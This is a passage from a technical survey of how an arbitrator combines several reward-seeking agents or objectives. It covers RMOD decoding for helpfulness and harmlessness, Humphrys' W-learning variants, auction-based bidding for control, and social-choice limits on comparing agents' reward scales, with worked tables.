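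Son and colleagues compared RMOD with the same procedure using equal weights, on prompts from a collection designed to test helpfulness and harmlessness. RMOD raised the worst-case reward from 1.12 to 1.27. In one example, a user asked the model about the ugliest part of its body. The equal-weights response scored 1.88 for harmlessness and −0.35 for helpfulness, while RMOD's scored 1.41 and 1.15. RMOD's total was also higher, which can happen because both methods choose one block at a time and rely on predictions.

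The advantage was smaller when GPT-4o judged the responses. For 1,024 prompts, Son and colleagues compared the lower of each response's two scores with the lower score of the reference model's response. RMOD won 59.1% of the time, against 57.6% for equal weights. That gap is about as large as the sampling error in either figure, so the judged results are weak evidence that RMOD is better.

They also tested a simpler method, in which the reference model wrote several complete responses and the program picked one using the reward models directly. These are the percentages of wins by the same measure:

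| Program picks the highest | 2 responses | 4 responses | 8 responses | 16 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower of the two rewards | 53.5 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 52.6 |
| Average of the two rewards | 54.2 | 54.4 | 56.3 | 57.0 |
| Helpfulness reward | 54.9 | 58.2 | 57.4 | 58.5 |
| Harmlessness reward | 52.3 | 52.7 | 51.6 | 51.1 |

Picking by the lower reward did worse than picking by the average at every size, even though the judge's measure was based on the lower score. Son and colleagues attribute this to the harmlessness reward model, whose errors had more effect as the program searched through more responses. Harmlessness tended to be the lower of the two rewards, so the minimum depended heavily on the less reliable model. Taking the minimum of an ensemble guards against one model that scores too high, but when each model measures a different objective, no other model checks the score that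 sets the minimum.

RMOD took less than 4.5% longer than the equal-weight method. Son and colleagues also trained a model to imitate RMOD's responses. This model wrote responses about ten times faster and had a judged win rate of 57.9%. On another collection of prompts, with up to ten objectives such as autonomy, justice and compassion, RMOD consistently had a higher worst-case reward than the equal-weight method. Both methods did worse as the number of objectives grew, since improving one objective was more likely to harm another.

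Later methods balance objectives in other ways. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment*, treat the objectives as players that each offer the language model incentives for particular tokens, and the model follows the equilibrium of this game. Karmakar, Parvatikar and colleagues (2026), in *Swiss-Knife*, compare candidate responses in pairs. They proved that this limits how far a corrupted reward can shift the result, and their method had the best balance of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness among the six they tested. It first uses the current batch of candidates to put the rewards on a common scale, so that a reward model with larger units does not dominate. Because the scale depends on every candidate in the batch, a response the method would never choose could still affect which one it picks.

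## When agents can only suggest: W-learning, bidding and compromise

With the full table for A, B and C, the worst-loss rule picks action 4, under which no agent loses more than 4. An arbitrator that picks only among suggestions can't pick action 4, because no agent suggests it. The largest losses under the three suggested actions are 9, 6 and 8, so the rule picks action 2, where A loses 6. The other three sensible rules pick the same actions as before, because an agent suggests each of them.

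The restriction raises the largest loss from 4 to 6, although it happens to lower the total loss from 9 to 8. In other cases it makes the outcome worse for some agents and better for none. Suppose one piece of dirt lies three squares north of the house robot, another lies three squares east, and a different agent wants each piece. The robot can move diagonally, so a step north-east brings it within two squares of both. That step is as good for the first agent as a step north, and as good for the second as a step east. But each agent reports only one action, even when several are equally good for it. If the reports are "north" and "east", the arbitrator never considers north-east.

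An arbitrator with the full table could still calculate the losses of 9, 6 and 8 before choosing among the suggestions. When agents don't share actions, nobody can calculate the losses, so the agents have to learn them from experience.

### Learning what it costs to be ignored

Humphrys, in *W-learning (Minimize the Worst Unhappiness)*, gave each agent one extra number for each state. This number, W_i(x), estimates how much agent i loses in state x when the body does something other than what it suggested. The body obeys the agent with the highest W, which is called the leader. Every other agent then compares what it expected from its own suggestion with what it got:

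W_i(x) := (1 − α) W_i(x) + α [Q_i(x,a_i) − (r_i + γ max_b Q_i(y,b))]

The first term in the square brackets is the value of the agent's own suggestion. The terms after the minus sign are the reward it received and the discounted value of the state where the body ended up. The learning rate, α, takes the values 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, which makes W the plain average of the losses so far. The agents normally learn their Q-values first.

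An agent can make this update without recognising the action that the body took or knowing which agent suggested it. It stores only one number per state, however many foreign actions the other agents bring.

The leader doesn't update its W. If it did, its W would sink towards zero, because an agent loses nothing on average when the body obeys it. Another agent would then overtake it, the new leader's W would sink too, and control would change hands forever. Humphrys also considered letting the ignored agents keep adding their losses to W, but then W would grow without limit.

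Suppose A, B and C have exact Q-values, every action has a certain result, and all three start with a W of 0. If C happens to lead first, the numbers change like this each time the body returns to the state:

| Visit | Leader | W of A afterwards | W of B afterwards | W of C afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | A | 8 | 7.5 | 2 |
| 3 | A | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| 4 | A | 8 | 8.25 | 2 |
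| 5 | B | 7 | 8.25 | 2 |
| 6 | B | 6.67 | 8.25 | 2 |

On the first visit the body takes action 3. A loses 8 and B loses 6, so A takes the lead. The body then takes action 1, and B loses 9 each time. B's average still includes the earlier 6, so B needs three more visits to pass A. Once B leads, the body takes action 2 and A loses only 6 per visit. A's average falls towards 6, so B keeps control and the body stays with action 2.

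The lead can't go on changing, because each new leader needs a higher number than the last and the losses have an upper limit. A leader can, however, keep control that it doesn't deserve. If its W starts at a high random value, the others may never catch up, so Humphrys started every W at zero or below. An agent may also take the lead after one unusually bad result, and its W then stays at that level because leaders don't update. His remedy was to pick the leader at random at first, favouring agents with higher numbers:

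p(k) = e^{W_k(x)/T} / Σ_i e^{W_i(x)/T}

When the temperature T is high, all the agents have a similar chance of leading, and each one collects a fair sample of losses. As T falls, the agent with the highest W leads almost every time.

W-learning also explains how a body can stick to one job without a timer. Marvin Minsky warned that an animal with food to the north and water to the south might eat a little, set off for the water, and be starving again before it arrived. Humphrys pointed out that an agent's W rises as its goal gets closer. Suppose a reward of 1 is within reach and γ is 0.6. The agent seeking the reward loses 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 if the body ignores that agent for one step. If the reward is a step further off, the loss is only 0.6 − 0.36 = 0.24. A hungry and thirsty animal standing beside food will therefore go on eating until its hunger, and with it the reward for eating, has dropped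 far enough for the agent seeking water to have the higher W.

The method becomes cruder when each agent senses only part of the state. The fire agent might sense smoke to the south but not where the dirt is. If the dirt is also to the south, the dirt agent moves the robot south, as the fire agent would, and the fire agent loses nothing. If the dirt is to the north, the fire agent might lose 0.6. The fire agent can't tell these situations apart, so if they are equally common, its W settles at 0.3. A dirt agent with a W of 0.4 would then win even when the dirt is to the north and the fire agent stands to lose 0.6.

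### Settling the contest in one timestep

If the agents do share actions, each one can look up its loss under the leader's suggestion in its own row of Q-values, without waiting for experience. In Negotiated W-learning, the agents use this to settle on a leader before the body moves. The arbitrator picks a first leader at random and sets its W to 0. Every other agent sets its W to the loss it would suffer under the leader's suggestion. If the highest of these is above the leader's W, the agent with that W becomes the new leader and keeps its W, and the others recalculate their losses. When no other agent has a higher W than the leader, the body takes the leader's suggested action.

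For A, B and C, the contest ends at action 2 from every start. The numbers in brackets are the leaders' W-values:

| First leader | Second leader | Third leader | Action taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (0) | B (9) | none | 2 |
| B (0) | A (6) | B (9) | 2 |
| C (0) | A (8) | B (9) | 2 |

In the second row, B leads, loses the lead and gets it back. B's first W was 0 because the arbitrator had picked B at random, so A could overtake it with a loss of 6. B would then lose 9 under A's suggestion, so it retakes the lead with a W that A can't beat. The change from B to A raised the largest loss from 6 to 9. Every change of leader except the last raises the largest loss, and the last either reduces it or leaves it the same.

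The contest always stops, because an agent can't lose the lead twice. When an agent first loses the lead, the new leader's W is the largest loss that the old leader's suggestion causes. Every later leader has a higher W. If the old leader returns, its W is therefore above any loss that its suggestion can cause, so it keeps the lead. With n agents, the contest lasts at most n + 1 rounds.

### Why the winner may not be the best choice

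The first leader doesn't matter in the table for A, B and C, but it can matter elsewhere. Humphrys illustrated this with the four agents that showed why a body shouldn't guard against a loss that won't happen. Their losses are:

| Agent | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Action 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.01 |
| Second | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.01 |
| Third | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
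| Fourth | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |

Each action is some agent's suggestion, so restricting the choice to suggestions excludes no action, and the worst-loss rule picks action 3. The contest also ends at action 3 if the fourth agent leads first. The third agent would lose 0.5 under action 4, so it takes the lead, and it keeps the lead because no agent loses more than 0.3 under action 3.

If the first agent starts in the lead, the second stands to lose 1, so it takes over with a W of 1. The first agent then stands to lose exactly 1, which isn't enough to take the lead back. The body takes action 2, with a largest loss of 1 instead of 0.3. If the second agent starts in the lead, the body takes action 1 in the same way. The third agent never leads in either case, because its 0.5 is too small.

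The contest goes wrong because a leader's number is what it would have lost under the previous leader, which may be irrelevant to the choice that remains. Humphrys' thesis gives a starker example with three agents. The second agent would lose 9 if the third agent's suggestion were followed, the first would lose 3 if the second's were followed, and there are no other losses. Obeying the first agent would therefore satisfy everyone. But if the third agent leads first, the second takes over with a 9, and the first can't replace it with only a 3.

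An agent with little at stake also has trouble getting a good suggestion accepted. Suppose a fourth agent joins A, B and C and expects 1 from action 4 and 0 from anything else. Action 4 is now on the list of suggestions, and the worst-loss rule would choose it, since nobody would lose more than 4. The contest still ends at action 2 from every start, because the new agent never loses more than 1, so it can't overtake anyone.

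Humphrys considered starting with the agent whose suggestion has the highest total value. This alone barely helps, because the first leader has a W of 0 and almost always loses the lead. He then let an agent take over only if its current loss is larger than any loss it would cause. With this rule, his four-agent case starts at action 4, moves to action 3 and stops there. The case with A, B and C starts at action 2 and stays there, because A loses 6 under action 2 but would make B lose 9 by taking over.

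He accepted that none of this is needed if the arbitrator can see the full table, since it can apply the worst-loss rule directly. He liked the contest because the agents could run it among themselves, without a central calculation. The contest also avoids searching every action when there are very many, but an arbitrator could avoid that search just as well by applying the worst-loss rule only to the suggested actions.

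### Adding up the losses an agent causes

Collective W-learning is the equivalent method for the sum rule. W_i(x) estimates the total loss that the other agents suffer when the body obeys agent i, and the body obeys the agent with the *lowest* W. Only the leader's W changes after each step, because only its action has been tried. For A, B and C, the W values would settle at 11, 8 and 14, so the body would obey B and take action 2.

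Every agent has to lead at least once to show how much harm its suggestion does. An agent that starts with a high W might never lead, so here too the W-values start at zero or below. The method also needs agents that sense the full state. The total harm the recharging agent causes by moving towards its base depends on where the dirt, fire and people are. If it can't sense them, its W is an average over nearly everything that could be happening in the house.

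### The house robot experiment

Humphrys compared these methods in the simulated house. The robot earned 1 point for picking up dirt, 5 for putting out a fire and 0.1 for arriving at its base. It lost 1 point for getting in the family's way, 0.1 for every timestep with an unwatched stranger or a fire in the house, and a further 0.5 if the fire was large. Each test lasted 20,000 timesteps and covered about 30 random layouts of the house.

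He used eight agents for the W-learning methods and the best-value rule. Each had one goal: collecting dirt, reaching the base, following strangers, avoiding the family, putting out fires, identifying people, moving into open space or following walls. The agents learned their Q-values over 300,000 random timesteps. Each received a reward of 1 for success and no information about the overall score.

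The overall score still shaped the results, because Humphrys used it to tune the agents' strengths. He multiplied each agent's Q-values by a constant and ran a genetic search for the best set of eight constants. The search started with 60 random sets, combined and varied those with the highest scores, and continued for 30 generations. These are the best scores he found:

| Method | Points per 100 timesteps |
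|---|---|
| Single Q-learner | 6.285 |
| Hand-written ranking of goals | 8.612 |
| W-learning, agents with partial views | 13.446 |
| Hierarchical Q-learning | 13.641 |
| W-learning, agents with the full view | 14.871 |
| Best-value rule | 15.313 |
| Negotiated W-learning | 18.212 |

Hierarchical Q-learning, which Long-Ji Lin proposed in 1993, is the system in which a further component learns which agent to follow. That component and the single Q-learner both learned directly from the overall score. Humphrys adjusted both methods' neural networks to get the best results he could, but he did not run a genetic search for them, and the hierarchical system had five agents instead of eight. The gap between these two methods and the rest is therefore partly due to tuning.

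The last four methods that use agents' own numbers had equal amounts of tuning, which makes them easier to compare. W-learning improved as the agents' information improved, from partial views to the full view and then to exact losses. The full-view version was handicapped by having to store its W-values in a neural network. Training such a network on one state shifts its output for others, so the leader's W-value would not stay fixed. Humphrys got round this by obeying agents at random while they learned, but each W then became an average loss over all the possible leaders instead of the loss under the winning agent.

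Negotiated W-learning can take opportunities that the best-value rule misses. It beat that rule by almost 3 points, although Humphrys thought the house offered few such opportunities. This suggests that the two other versions of W-learning fell behind mainly because their numbers were inaccurate. Humphrys was more cautious in a 1996 conference paper, calling the choice between losses and plain Q-values "perhaps still an open question".

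The contests in Negotiated W-learning were short. With eight agents they could have lasted nine rounds, but over almost 40,000 timesteps, 68% of them took two rounds, 30% took three, and none took more than five. Usually a second agent replaced the randomly chosen first leader and kept the lead.

In the winning collection from the search, the agent for identifying people had a strength of 1.00, the one for collecting dirt 0.87 and the one for fighting fires only 0.34, although a fire was worth five times as much as a piece of dirt. Strengths need not match how much the owner cares about each job, because they are set to make the whole collection work. The agent for reaching the base had a strength of 0.01. In the version with partial views, Humphrys found that that agent had almost nothing to do, because other agents took the robot past the base often enough.

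Agents sometimes did better when the body ignored them. In the same version, the agent for identifying people had a W of about −0.1 to −0.2 in most of the states where it could see an unidentified person. The agent for following strangers was already heading for that person, in case they were a stranger, and this did the identifying agent's job for it. An agent with a negative W drops out of the contest, rightly in this case.

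Humphrys did not test the pure worst-loss rule, the sum rule or Collective W-learning, so his experiment provides no direct evidence about whether a body does better when it can take actions that no agent suggested. He expected the pure worst-loss rule to beat Negotiated W-learning, because that rule can find the action that Negotiated W-learning searches for but may miss.

### Whether compromise actions pay

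Negotiated W-learning got the top score while taking only actions that at least one agent had suggested. This restriction may rule out few moves, because eight agents can suggest most of the robot's nine moves between them. A step that is the second choice of both the dirt agent and the fire agent may be the first choice of the agent that seeks open space. The more agents there are, the less the robot loses by choosing only among their suggestions, although it may not take the suggestion of an agent with little at stake.

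In 1993, Toby Tyrrell compared several ways of choosing actions for a simulated animal. A free-flow hierarchy, which adds up the preferences of many parts of the system, did better than a hierarchical decision structure, which commits to one activity before choosing a movement. Humphrys classed the first as a form of the sum rule and the second as a form of the best-value rule. Tyrrell's result shows the value of using more of the table, and compromise may account for only part of it, because the sum rule can do better without compromising. For A, B and C, it takes action 2, which B suggested, and still gets a higher total than the best-value rule.

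In a 2007 study, Frederick Crabbe compared the best possible behaviour when compromises are allowed with behaviour that pursues one goal at a time. He found that compromising brought surprisingly little benefit, and suggested that it might help more with broad choices, such as whether to forage, than with single movements. A body that moves one step at a time can often serve the second goal after the first, so it has less need for a step that partly serves both.

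### Bidding for control

Deep W-Networks update W-learning with two neural networks for each goal. One learns the Q-values, and the other learns W from what the agent expected minus what it got when the body did not follow its suggestion, as in Humphrys' formula. *Auction-Based Online Policy Adaptation for Evolving Objectives* (Shabadi and Mallik, 2026) compares this method with one in which the agents choose their own bids for control.

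Their main example is a robot that delivers food to hungry cats. Each cat has its own agent, and a cat that waits too long disappears. At regular intervals, every agent suggests an action and makes a bid between 0 and a fixed maximum. The highest bidder controls the robot until the next auction, with ties broken at random. When a new cat appears, the system adds another copy of the same trained agent. The agents simultaneously learn how to move and how much to bid, and they can see where the other cats are.

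In W-learning, a formula determines each agent's number, so an agent cannot exaggerate. But an agent that learns to bid for its own benefit would soon learn to bid the maximum every time. Shabadi and Mallik therefore subtract a penalty from the agent's reward during training, equal to the bid times a constant, ρ. The penalty applies only to the winner in the version called Winner-Pays, and to every bidder in All-Pay. Without the penalty, all the agents overbid and the robot did worse. When the penalty was too large, the agents tended to stop bidding.

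What a bid should reflect is the agent's control gain:

G_i = V_i(win) − V_i(lose)

V_i(win) is the reward that agent i can expect from now on if it controls the robot until the next auction. V_i(lose) is what it can expect if control goes to the rival that would be worst for it. If the nearby cats are all in one corner, an agent gains little by winning, because its rivals would take the robot there too.

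If we use the Q-values in the table for these expectations, the control gains of A, B and C are 8, 9 and 2. For example, A gets 10 if it wins and 2 if C does. Shabadi and Mallik proved that under Winner-Pays the agent with the largest gain wins in any pure Nash equilibrium, a set of non-random bids in which no agent could do better by changing only its own bid. The result requires that bids are whole numbers, that the maximum bid costs more than any agent's gain, and that the largest gain exceeds the others by more than ρ.

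The proof shows that if any other agent won, its rival should have outbid it. Let ρ be 0.5 and the maximum bid 20. If A won with a bid of 15, it would pay 7.5, which is less than its gain of 8. But B could bid 16 and pay 8 for a gain of 9, so B should have bid more. A can't prevent this by raising its own bid, because a bid of 16 would use up its whole gain. In one equilibrium, B bids 16, A bids 15 and C bids 0, so the robot obeys B.

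All-Pay gives a weaker guarantee. With at least three agents and a clear first and second place, the only equilibrium has the top two bidding at random within a range. The agent with the largest gain, G_1, then wins with probability

1 − G_2 / (2G_1)

where G_2 is the second-largest gain. For A, B and C, this is 1 − 8/18, so B wins only 56% of the time. If the second-largest gain were 1 instead of 8, B would win 94% of the time. The auction is therefore reliable when one goal is much more urgent than the rest, and close to a coin toss when two are about equally urgent.

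The definition of control gain also assumes that control would otherwise go to the worst rival, so agents again guard against losses that won't happen. Suppose the first of Humphrys' four agents expects 1.2 from action 1 instead of 1. The control gains are then 1.2, 1, 0.5 and 0.3. By the theorem, the first agent gets control if ρ is small enough, and the second agent loses 1, whereas no agent would have lost more than 0.5 under action 3.

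Shabadi and Mallik tested the method on the cat-feeding task, with eight cats on a grid of 30 by 30 squares, and on two Atari games in which each enemy ship had its own agent. They compared it with Deep W-Networks and with a single policy that learned to handle all the goals together. These are the average scores over ten runs. The cat-feeding score is the number of requests the robot met minus the number that expired:

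| Method | Cat feeding | Assault | Air-Raid |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-Pay auction | 72.5 | 577 | 3,870 |
| Winner-Pays auction | 49.4 | 556 | 3,903 |
| Deep W-Networks | −10.3 | 311 | 2,438 |
| Single policy | 51.8 | 359 | 3,549 |

All-Pay did best at feeding cats, despite its weaker guarantee. The single policy's score of 51.8 depended on a reward that gave more weight to urgent cats. With three other rewards its average score was below zero, so a designer using a single policy has to choose the reward carefully.

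Bidding may not always have been responsible for the improvement. In Assault, most bids were 0, so the winner was close to random, and Shabadi and Mallik acknowledge that the gain may have come from giving each ship its own agent. They are similarly cautious about the poor scores of Deep W-Networks, which also used a different method to learn the agents' movements. Those scores are a reason to doubt Deep W-Networks more than the idea of measuring losses.

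The auction still worked well when goals were added. Agents trained with eight cats could serve up to fourteen without retraining, and even the least-fed cat got about four meals per run on average. Another test added an agent to manage the robot's battery. The robot ran out of power 0.07 times on average, against 3.81 times for a single policy. However, the designers had boosted the battery agent's bids when the charge was low, so they had to decide for themselves how urgent a low battery was compared with a hungry cat.

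Shabadi and Mallik admit a limitation of the auction, which W-learning and the worst-loss rule share. If the most urgent cat is alone in one corner and all the others are in the opposite corner, the robot may go to the single cat, even though it could feed more cats in the other corner. No agent in the larger group has as much to gain as the lone cat's agent, and the auction never adds the group's gains together. Shabadi and Mallik propose letting groups of agents express a shared urgency, perhaps by voting. Each agent would then have to report how much it would gain if another agent won, which is more than a suggestion and a single bid can convey.

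## Whether the agents' numbers can be compared

The table of Q-values does not show whether C has little at stake or just counts its rewards in larger units. We can test how much this affects each rule's choice by rewriting C's numbers without changing what C wants.

### Changing one agent's scale

Suppose an extra reward at every timestep added 20 to each of C's Q-values, making them 20, 20, 22 and 21. Or suppose C's programmer had made every reward ten times as large, so that its Q-values were 0, 0, 20 and 10. In both cases C still prefers action 3, then action 4, and is indifferent between the other two. These are the actions that the rules choose:

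| Numbers used | Best-value | Worst-value | Sum | Worst-loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| C's values plus 20 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| C's values times 10 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Every agent's values cubed | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Adding 20 to each of C's values puts them all above anything A or B expects. C then controls the body under the best-value rule and has no influence under the worst-value rule. The sum rule still picks the same action because all four totals rise by 20, and C's losses stay the same.

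Multiplying C's values by 10 changes the action chosen under all four rules. Even the worst-loss rule switches away from action 4, because C's loss under that action rises from 1 to 10, while nobody loses more than 8 under action 3.

The last row cubes the numbers of all three agents. This keeps the twelve numbers in order, so the best-value and worst-value rules choose the same actions as before. But it widens the gaps between large numbers. A's 10 becomes 1,000, which is more than the 64 and 729 that A and B now contribute to action 2 combined, so the sum rule chooses action 1.

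In general, the rules respond to changes of scale like this:

| Change to the numbers | Best-value and worst-value | Sum and worst-loss |
|---|---|---|
| Add the same amount for every agent | Same choice | Same choice |
| Multiply by the same positive number for every agent | Same choice | Same choice |
| Make the same order-preserving change for every agent | Same choice | May change |
| Add a different amount for each agent | May change | Same choice |
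| Multiply by a different positive number for each agent | May change | May change |

The best-value and worst-value rules compare levels, such as whether A's 6 is more than B's 5. The sum and worst-loss rules compare differences, such as whether A loses more by dropping from 10 to 4 than B does by dropping from 9 to 5. A designer who can't make the comparison a rule depends on has no reason to trust that rule's choice.

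### Levels and differences of welfare

Economists worked out the same distinction for people. In 1951 Kenneth Arrow asked how to combine individuals' rankings of social states into one ranking for society. In 1970 Amartya Sen replaced the individual rankings with numbers for each person's welfare, and asked which changes to those numbers should leave society's ranking the same. *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach* (Roberts 2006) explains that comparing levels means judging whether one person is better off than another, while comparing differences means judging whether one person gains more from a change than another does.

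*Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice* (d'Aspremont and Gevers, 1977) adapts Milnor's theorem to people's welfare. It proves that if only differences in value can be compared across agents, the sum rule is the only rule that meets conditions much like Milnor's. The worst-loss rule also uses only differences, but it violates the condition that the ranking of two options must not depend on the other options.

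Suppose only levels are comparable, and a rule must treat people alike, favour any change that benefits everyone, and not jump when the numbers change slightly. Such a rule must always use the value at the same position in the order from best off to worst off (Blackorby and Bossert, 2004, *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*). With three agents, the top position gives the best-value rule and the bottom one the worst-value rule. The middle values under the four actions are 0, 4, 2 and 5, so a rule that used the middle position would choose action 4.

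Even if both levels and differences can be compared, the rule can't become more averse to inequality as inequality grows. In Roberts's example with two people, a society that is indifferent between giving both of them 10 and giving one 8 and the other 14 must also be indifferent between 10 each and either 9 and 12 or 6 and 18. The last two pairs only halve or double the gaps from 10, and the size of the unit has no meaning of its own.

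It is disputed whether different people's welfare can be compared, but a robot's designer can decide that one fire matters as much as five pieces of dirt. Humphrys points out in *Related work* that a very strong agent will always beat a weak one when it has something at stake, and won't compete when it doesn't. A designer can therefore reproduce a strict ranking of goals by scaling some agents to be much stronger than others.

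### Five conditions that cannot all hold

Setting a common scale is harder when different programmers have written the agents. Bhat, Isbell and Mateas (2006), in *On the Difficulty of Modular Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Partial Programming*, used Arrow's theorem to show that no arbitrator can fully avoid the problem. Simpkins and Isbell list the conditions that an ideal arbitrator would meet:

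- **Universality:** it works for any set of agents.
- **Unanimity:** if every agent prefers an action, it selects that action.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** its ranking of two actions doesn't depend on any other action.
- **Scale invariance:** changing one agent's scale doesn't affect its choice.
- **No dictator:** no agent gets its way every time.

With three or more actions, no arbitrator can meet all five conditions. The theorem assumes that the arbitrator's ranking of the actions has no cycles, and that "scale" covers both the zero point and the units of an agent's values.

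The proof begins by showing that only the agents' rankings can matter. C's values for actions 3 and 4 are 2 and 1. If we multiply them by 497 and subtract 494, they become 500 and 3. Blackorby and Bossert show that a change of this kind can turn any two unequal numbers into any other two in the same order. Scale invariance means the change makes no difference. Independence means the arbitrator can't use C's other values to judge how much C cares. So when the arbitrator compares actions 3 and 4, it can use only the fact that C prefers action 3.

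The rest is Arrow's argument. Leave out action 4, and suppose that C slightly prefers action 1 to action 2. The rankings are then:

| Agent | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Suppose A and B always prevail when they agree. Both prefer action 2 to action 3, so the arbitrator must rank 2 above 3. If it also ranks action 1 at least as high as action 2, it ranks 1 above 3, and A has prevailed against both B and C. If it ranks 2 above 1 instead, B has prevailed against both A and C. Either way, one agent has prevailed alone on a pair of actions. Because only rankings count, that agent will prevail on the same pair whenever the others oppose it, and similar steps extend its power to every pair.

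We assumed that A and B always prevail when they agree. Some agent or pair of agents must always prevail, because all three do by unanimity, and splitting the three into one agent and a pair leads to the same choice as splitting A and B did. The argument therefore always ends with a dictator.

None of the four sensible rules satisfies scale invariance. The sum rule and the worst-loss rule violate it only when an agent's units change, because adding a constant to all of an agent's values doesn't affect the result. The worst-loss rule also violates independence. None of the four has a built-in dictator, but under the best-value rule an agent can become one if a large enough constant is added to its values, as happened with C.

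The theorem is less of an obstacle in practice than it may seem, because the house robot's arbitrator needs to work with eight particular agents, not every possible set. Simpkins and Isbell value independence partly because it stops an agent from gaining influence by misreporting its preferences, but an ordinary Q-learner has no incentive to do that. A designer can therefore look for the condition whose removal would do the least harm.

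### Giving every agent the same range

An obvious remedy is to rescale each agent's values in the current state so that they run from 0 to 1:

| Agent | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Action 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Total | 1 | 1.25 | 1.33 | 1.56 |

The sum, worst-value and worst-loss rules now all take action 4, and would still do so if we added 20 to C's original values or multiplied them by 10. The best-value rule no longer works, because every agent's favourite action is worth 1. If we instead subtract each agent's average from its values and divide by their standard deviation, the totals for actions 1 to 4 are −0.68, 0.04, −0.06 and 0.70, so the sum rule again takes action 4.

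This is the right answer if C's values are in larger units, but not if C has little at stake. An animal's food agent, for example, should have more influence when the animal is hungrier, because it then has more to lose. After rescaling in each state, a slightly hungry animal's food agent would have as much influence as a starving one's. An almost indifferent agent would also have as much influence as one facing a disaster. If an agent were completely indifferent, the arbitrator would have to divide by zero.

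Using one scale for each agent across all states avoids this. If a designer divides the food agent's values by their average range over many states, hunger still makes the agent stronger. But the result depends on which states the designer includes. If fires are rare, the fire agent's average range will be small, and dividing by it will make the agent very strong when a fire breaks out.

Both kinds of rescaling also break independence. Suppose we add a fifth action worth −90 to A and 0 to B and C. A's range grows from 8 to 100, and its rescaled values for the first four actions become 1, 0.94, 0.92 and 0.96. These values are so close together that A has almost no influence on the choice among those four actions. Their totals are now 1, 1.94, 2.25 and 2.02, so the sum rule chooses action 3, which A likes least of the original four.

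Another approach uses the spread of an agent's values to measure how much the choice matters to it. *Integrating Reinforcement Learning into a Programming Language* (Simpkins, 2017) describes two such rules by Zhang, Song and Ballard. One follows the agent whose values have the largest standard deviation, and the other lets each agent vote for its suggested action, weighted by the standard deviation of its own values. The standard deviations for A, B and C are about 3.0, 3.3 and 0.8, so both rules take action 2. If we multiply C's values by 10, its standard deviation becomes 8.3 and both rules take action 3. As Simpkins notes, the rules still need the agents' rewards to be comparable.

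### Multiplying the values

The products of the agents' values for the four actions are 0, 0, 12 and 30, so a rule that maximises the product chooses action 4. Multiplying C's values by 10 makes the products 0, 0, 120 and 300. The rule still chooses action 4, because any change to an agent's units multiplies every action's product by the same number.

Adding 20 to C's values does affect the choice. The products become 0, 720, 132 and 630, so the rule selects action 2. The rule can also fail badly with negative values, because an action worth −3 to one agent and −4 to another has a product of 12, the same as an action worth 3 and 4.

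In 1950, John Nash proposed settling bargains between people by maximising the product of their gains over what they would get if they failed to agree. Zero therefore has a clear meaning: a party gains nothing over failing to agree. *The Nash Arbitration Scheme*, from the Kellogg School of Management, lists the conditions that lead to this method. Two of them are that the arbitrator treats the parties symmetrically and doesn't change the agreement on learning that some other agreement was impossible.

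The agents in one body have no such fallback, because even standing still is an action, and it may be a terrible one. A designer could measure each agent's gains from the value it would expect if the body acted at random, which is 5.5 for A, 4.25 for B and 0.75 for C. Only action 4 improves on this baseline for all three agents. However, adding or removing an action changes the baseline, so the rule would no longer satisfy independence.

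Sharing an arbitrary zero doesn't help either. D'Aspremont and Gevers proved that if a rule ignores each person's units and also ignores a shift applied to everyone, it must ignore separate shifts as well. For example, adding 10 to every agent's values, doubling C's, subtracting 10 from every agent's and then halving C's leaves A's and B's values where they started but raises C's by 5. A rule unaffected by any of these steps would also have to be unaffected by raising C's values alone, but that can change which action the product rule chooses.

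### Voting by rank

An arbitrator can avoid questions of scale by using only the order of each agent's preferences. In a Borda count, each of the three agents gives the four actions 3, 2, 1 and 0 points in order of preference, splitting the points between tied actions. The totals are 3.5, 4.5, 4 and 6, so action 4 wins. It also wins a majority vote against each of the other actions.

Adding an irrelevant action can change the result of a Borda count, because it changes the point gaps between the other actions. Majority votes on pairs of actions avoid this but can produce a cycle. If action 4 is unavailable and C slightly prefers action 1 to action 2, then action 1 beats action 2, action 2 beats action 3, and action 3 beats action 1.

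Ranks also leave out how much each agent stands to gain or lose. In Humphrys' example of one agent against six, the six would win a vote even if each gained only 0.01 and the other agent lost 10.

Rescaling, multiplying and voting all favour action 4, but their agreement is weak evidence for taking it, because all three stop C's small numbers from counting for less and action 4 is everyone's second choice. If the original numbers are comparable, action 2 still has the highest total.

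### Learning which agent to obey

In Simpkins and Isbell's method, Arbi-Q, an arbitrator learns from its own reward which agent to obey, as in hierarchical Q-learning, so it doesn't need to compare the agents' numbers. If an agent's numbers change but its preferred actions don't, the arbitrator gets the same results from obeying it.

They tested Arbi-Q with a simulated bunny on a grid of 5 by 5 squares, which had to find food while avoiding a wolf. The two agents and the arbitrator received these rewards:

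| Event | Food agent | Wolf agent | Arbitrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bunny finds food | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Bunny meets the wolf | −0.1 | −1 | 0 |
| Neither | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

One experiment compared Arbi-Q with the sum rule for controlling a bunny, then repeated the comparison with all the wolf agent's rewards multiplied by 10, as if another programmer had written that agent. Learning was paused 100 times during training, and the bunny was tested over 1,000 episodes each time. The two methods reached similar scores with the original rewards. With the larger rewards, the sum rule settled at a lower score and Arbi-Q was unaffected.

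Simpkins' thesis illustrates how scaling the other agent could kill the bunny. The wolf stands immediately to the bunny's right, with food just beyond it. With γ at 0.9 and slightly different rewards for the wolf agent, these are the Q-values, after correcting a small slip in the printed arithmetic:

| | Right | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Food agent | 0.8 | 0.62 |
| Wolf agent | −0.4 | 0.95 |
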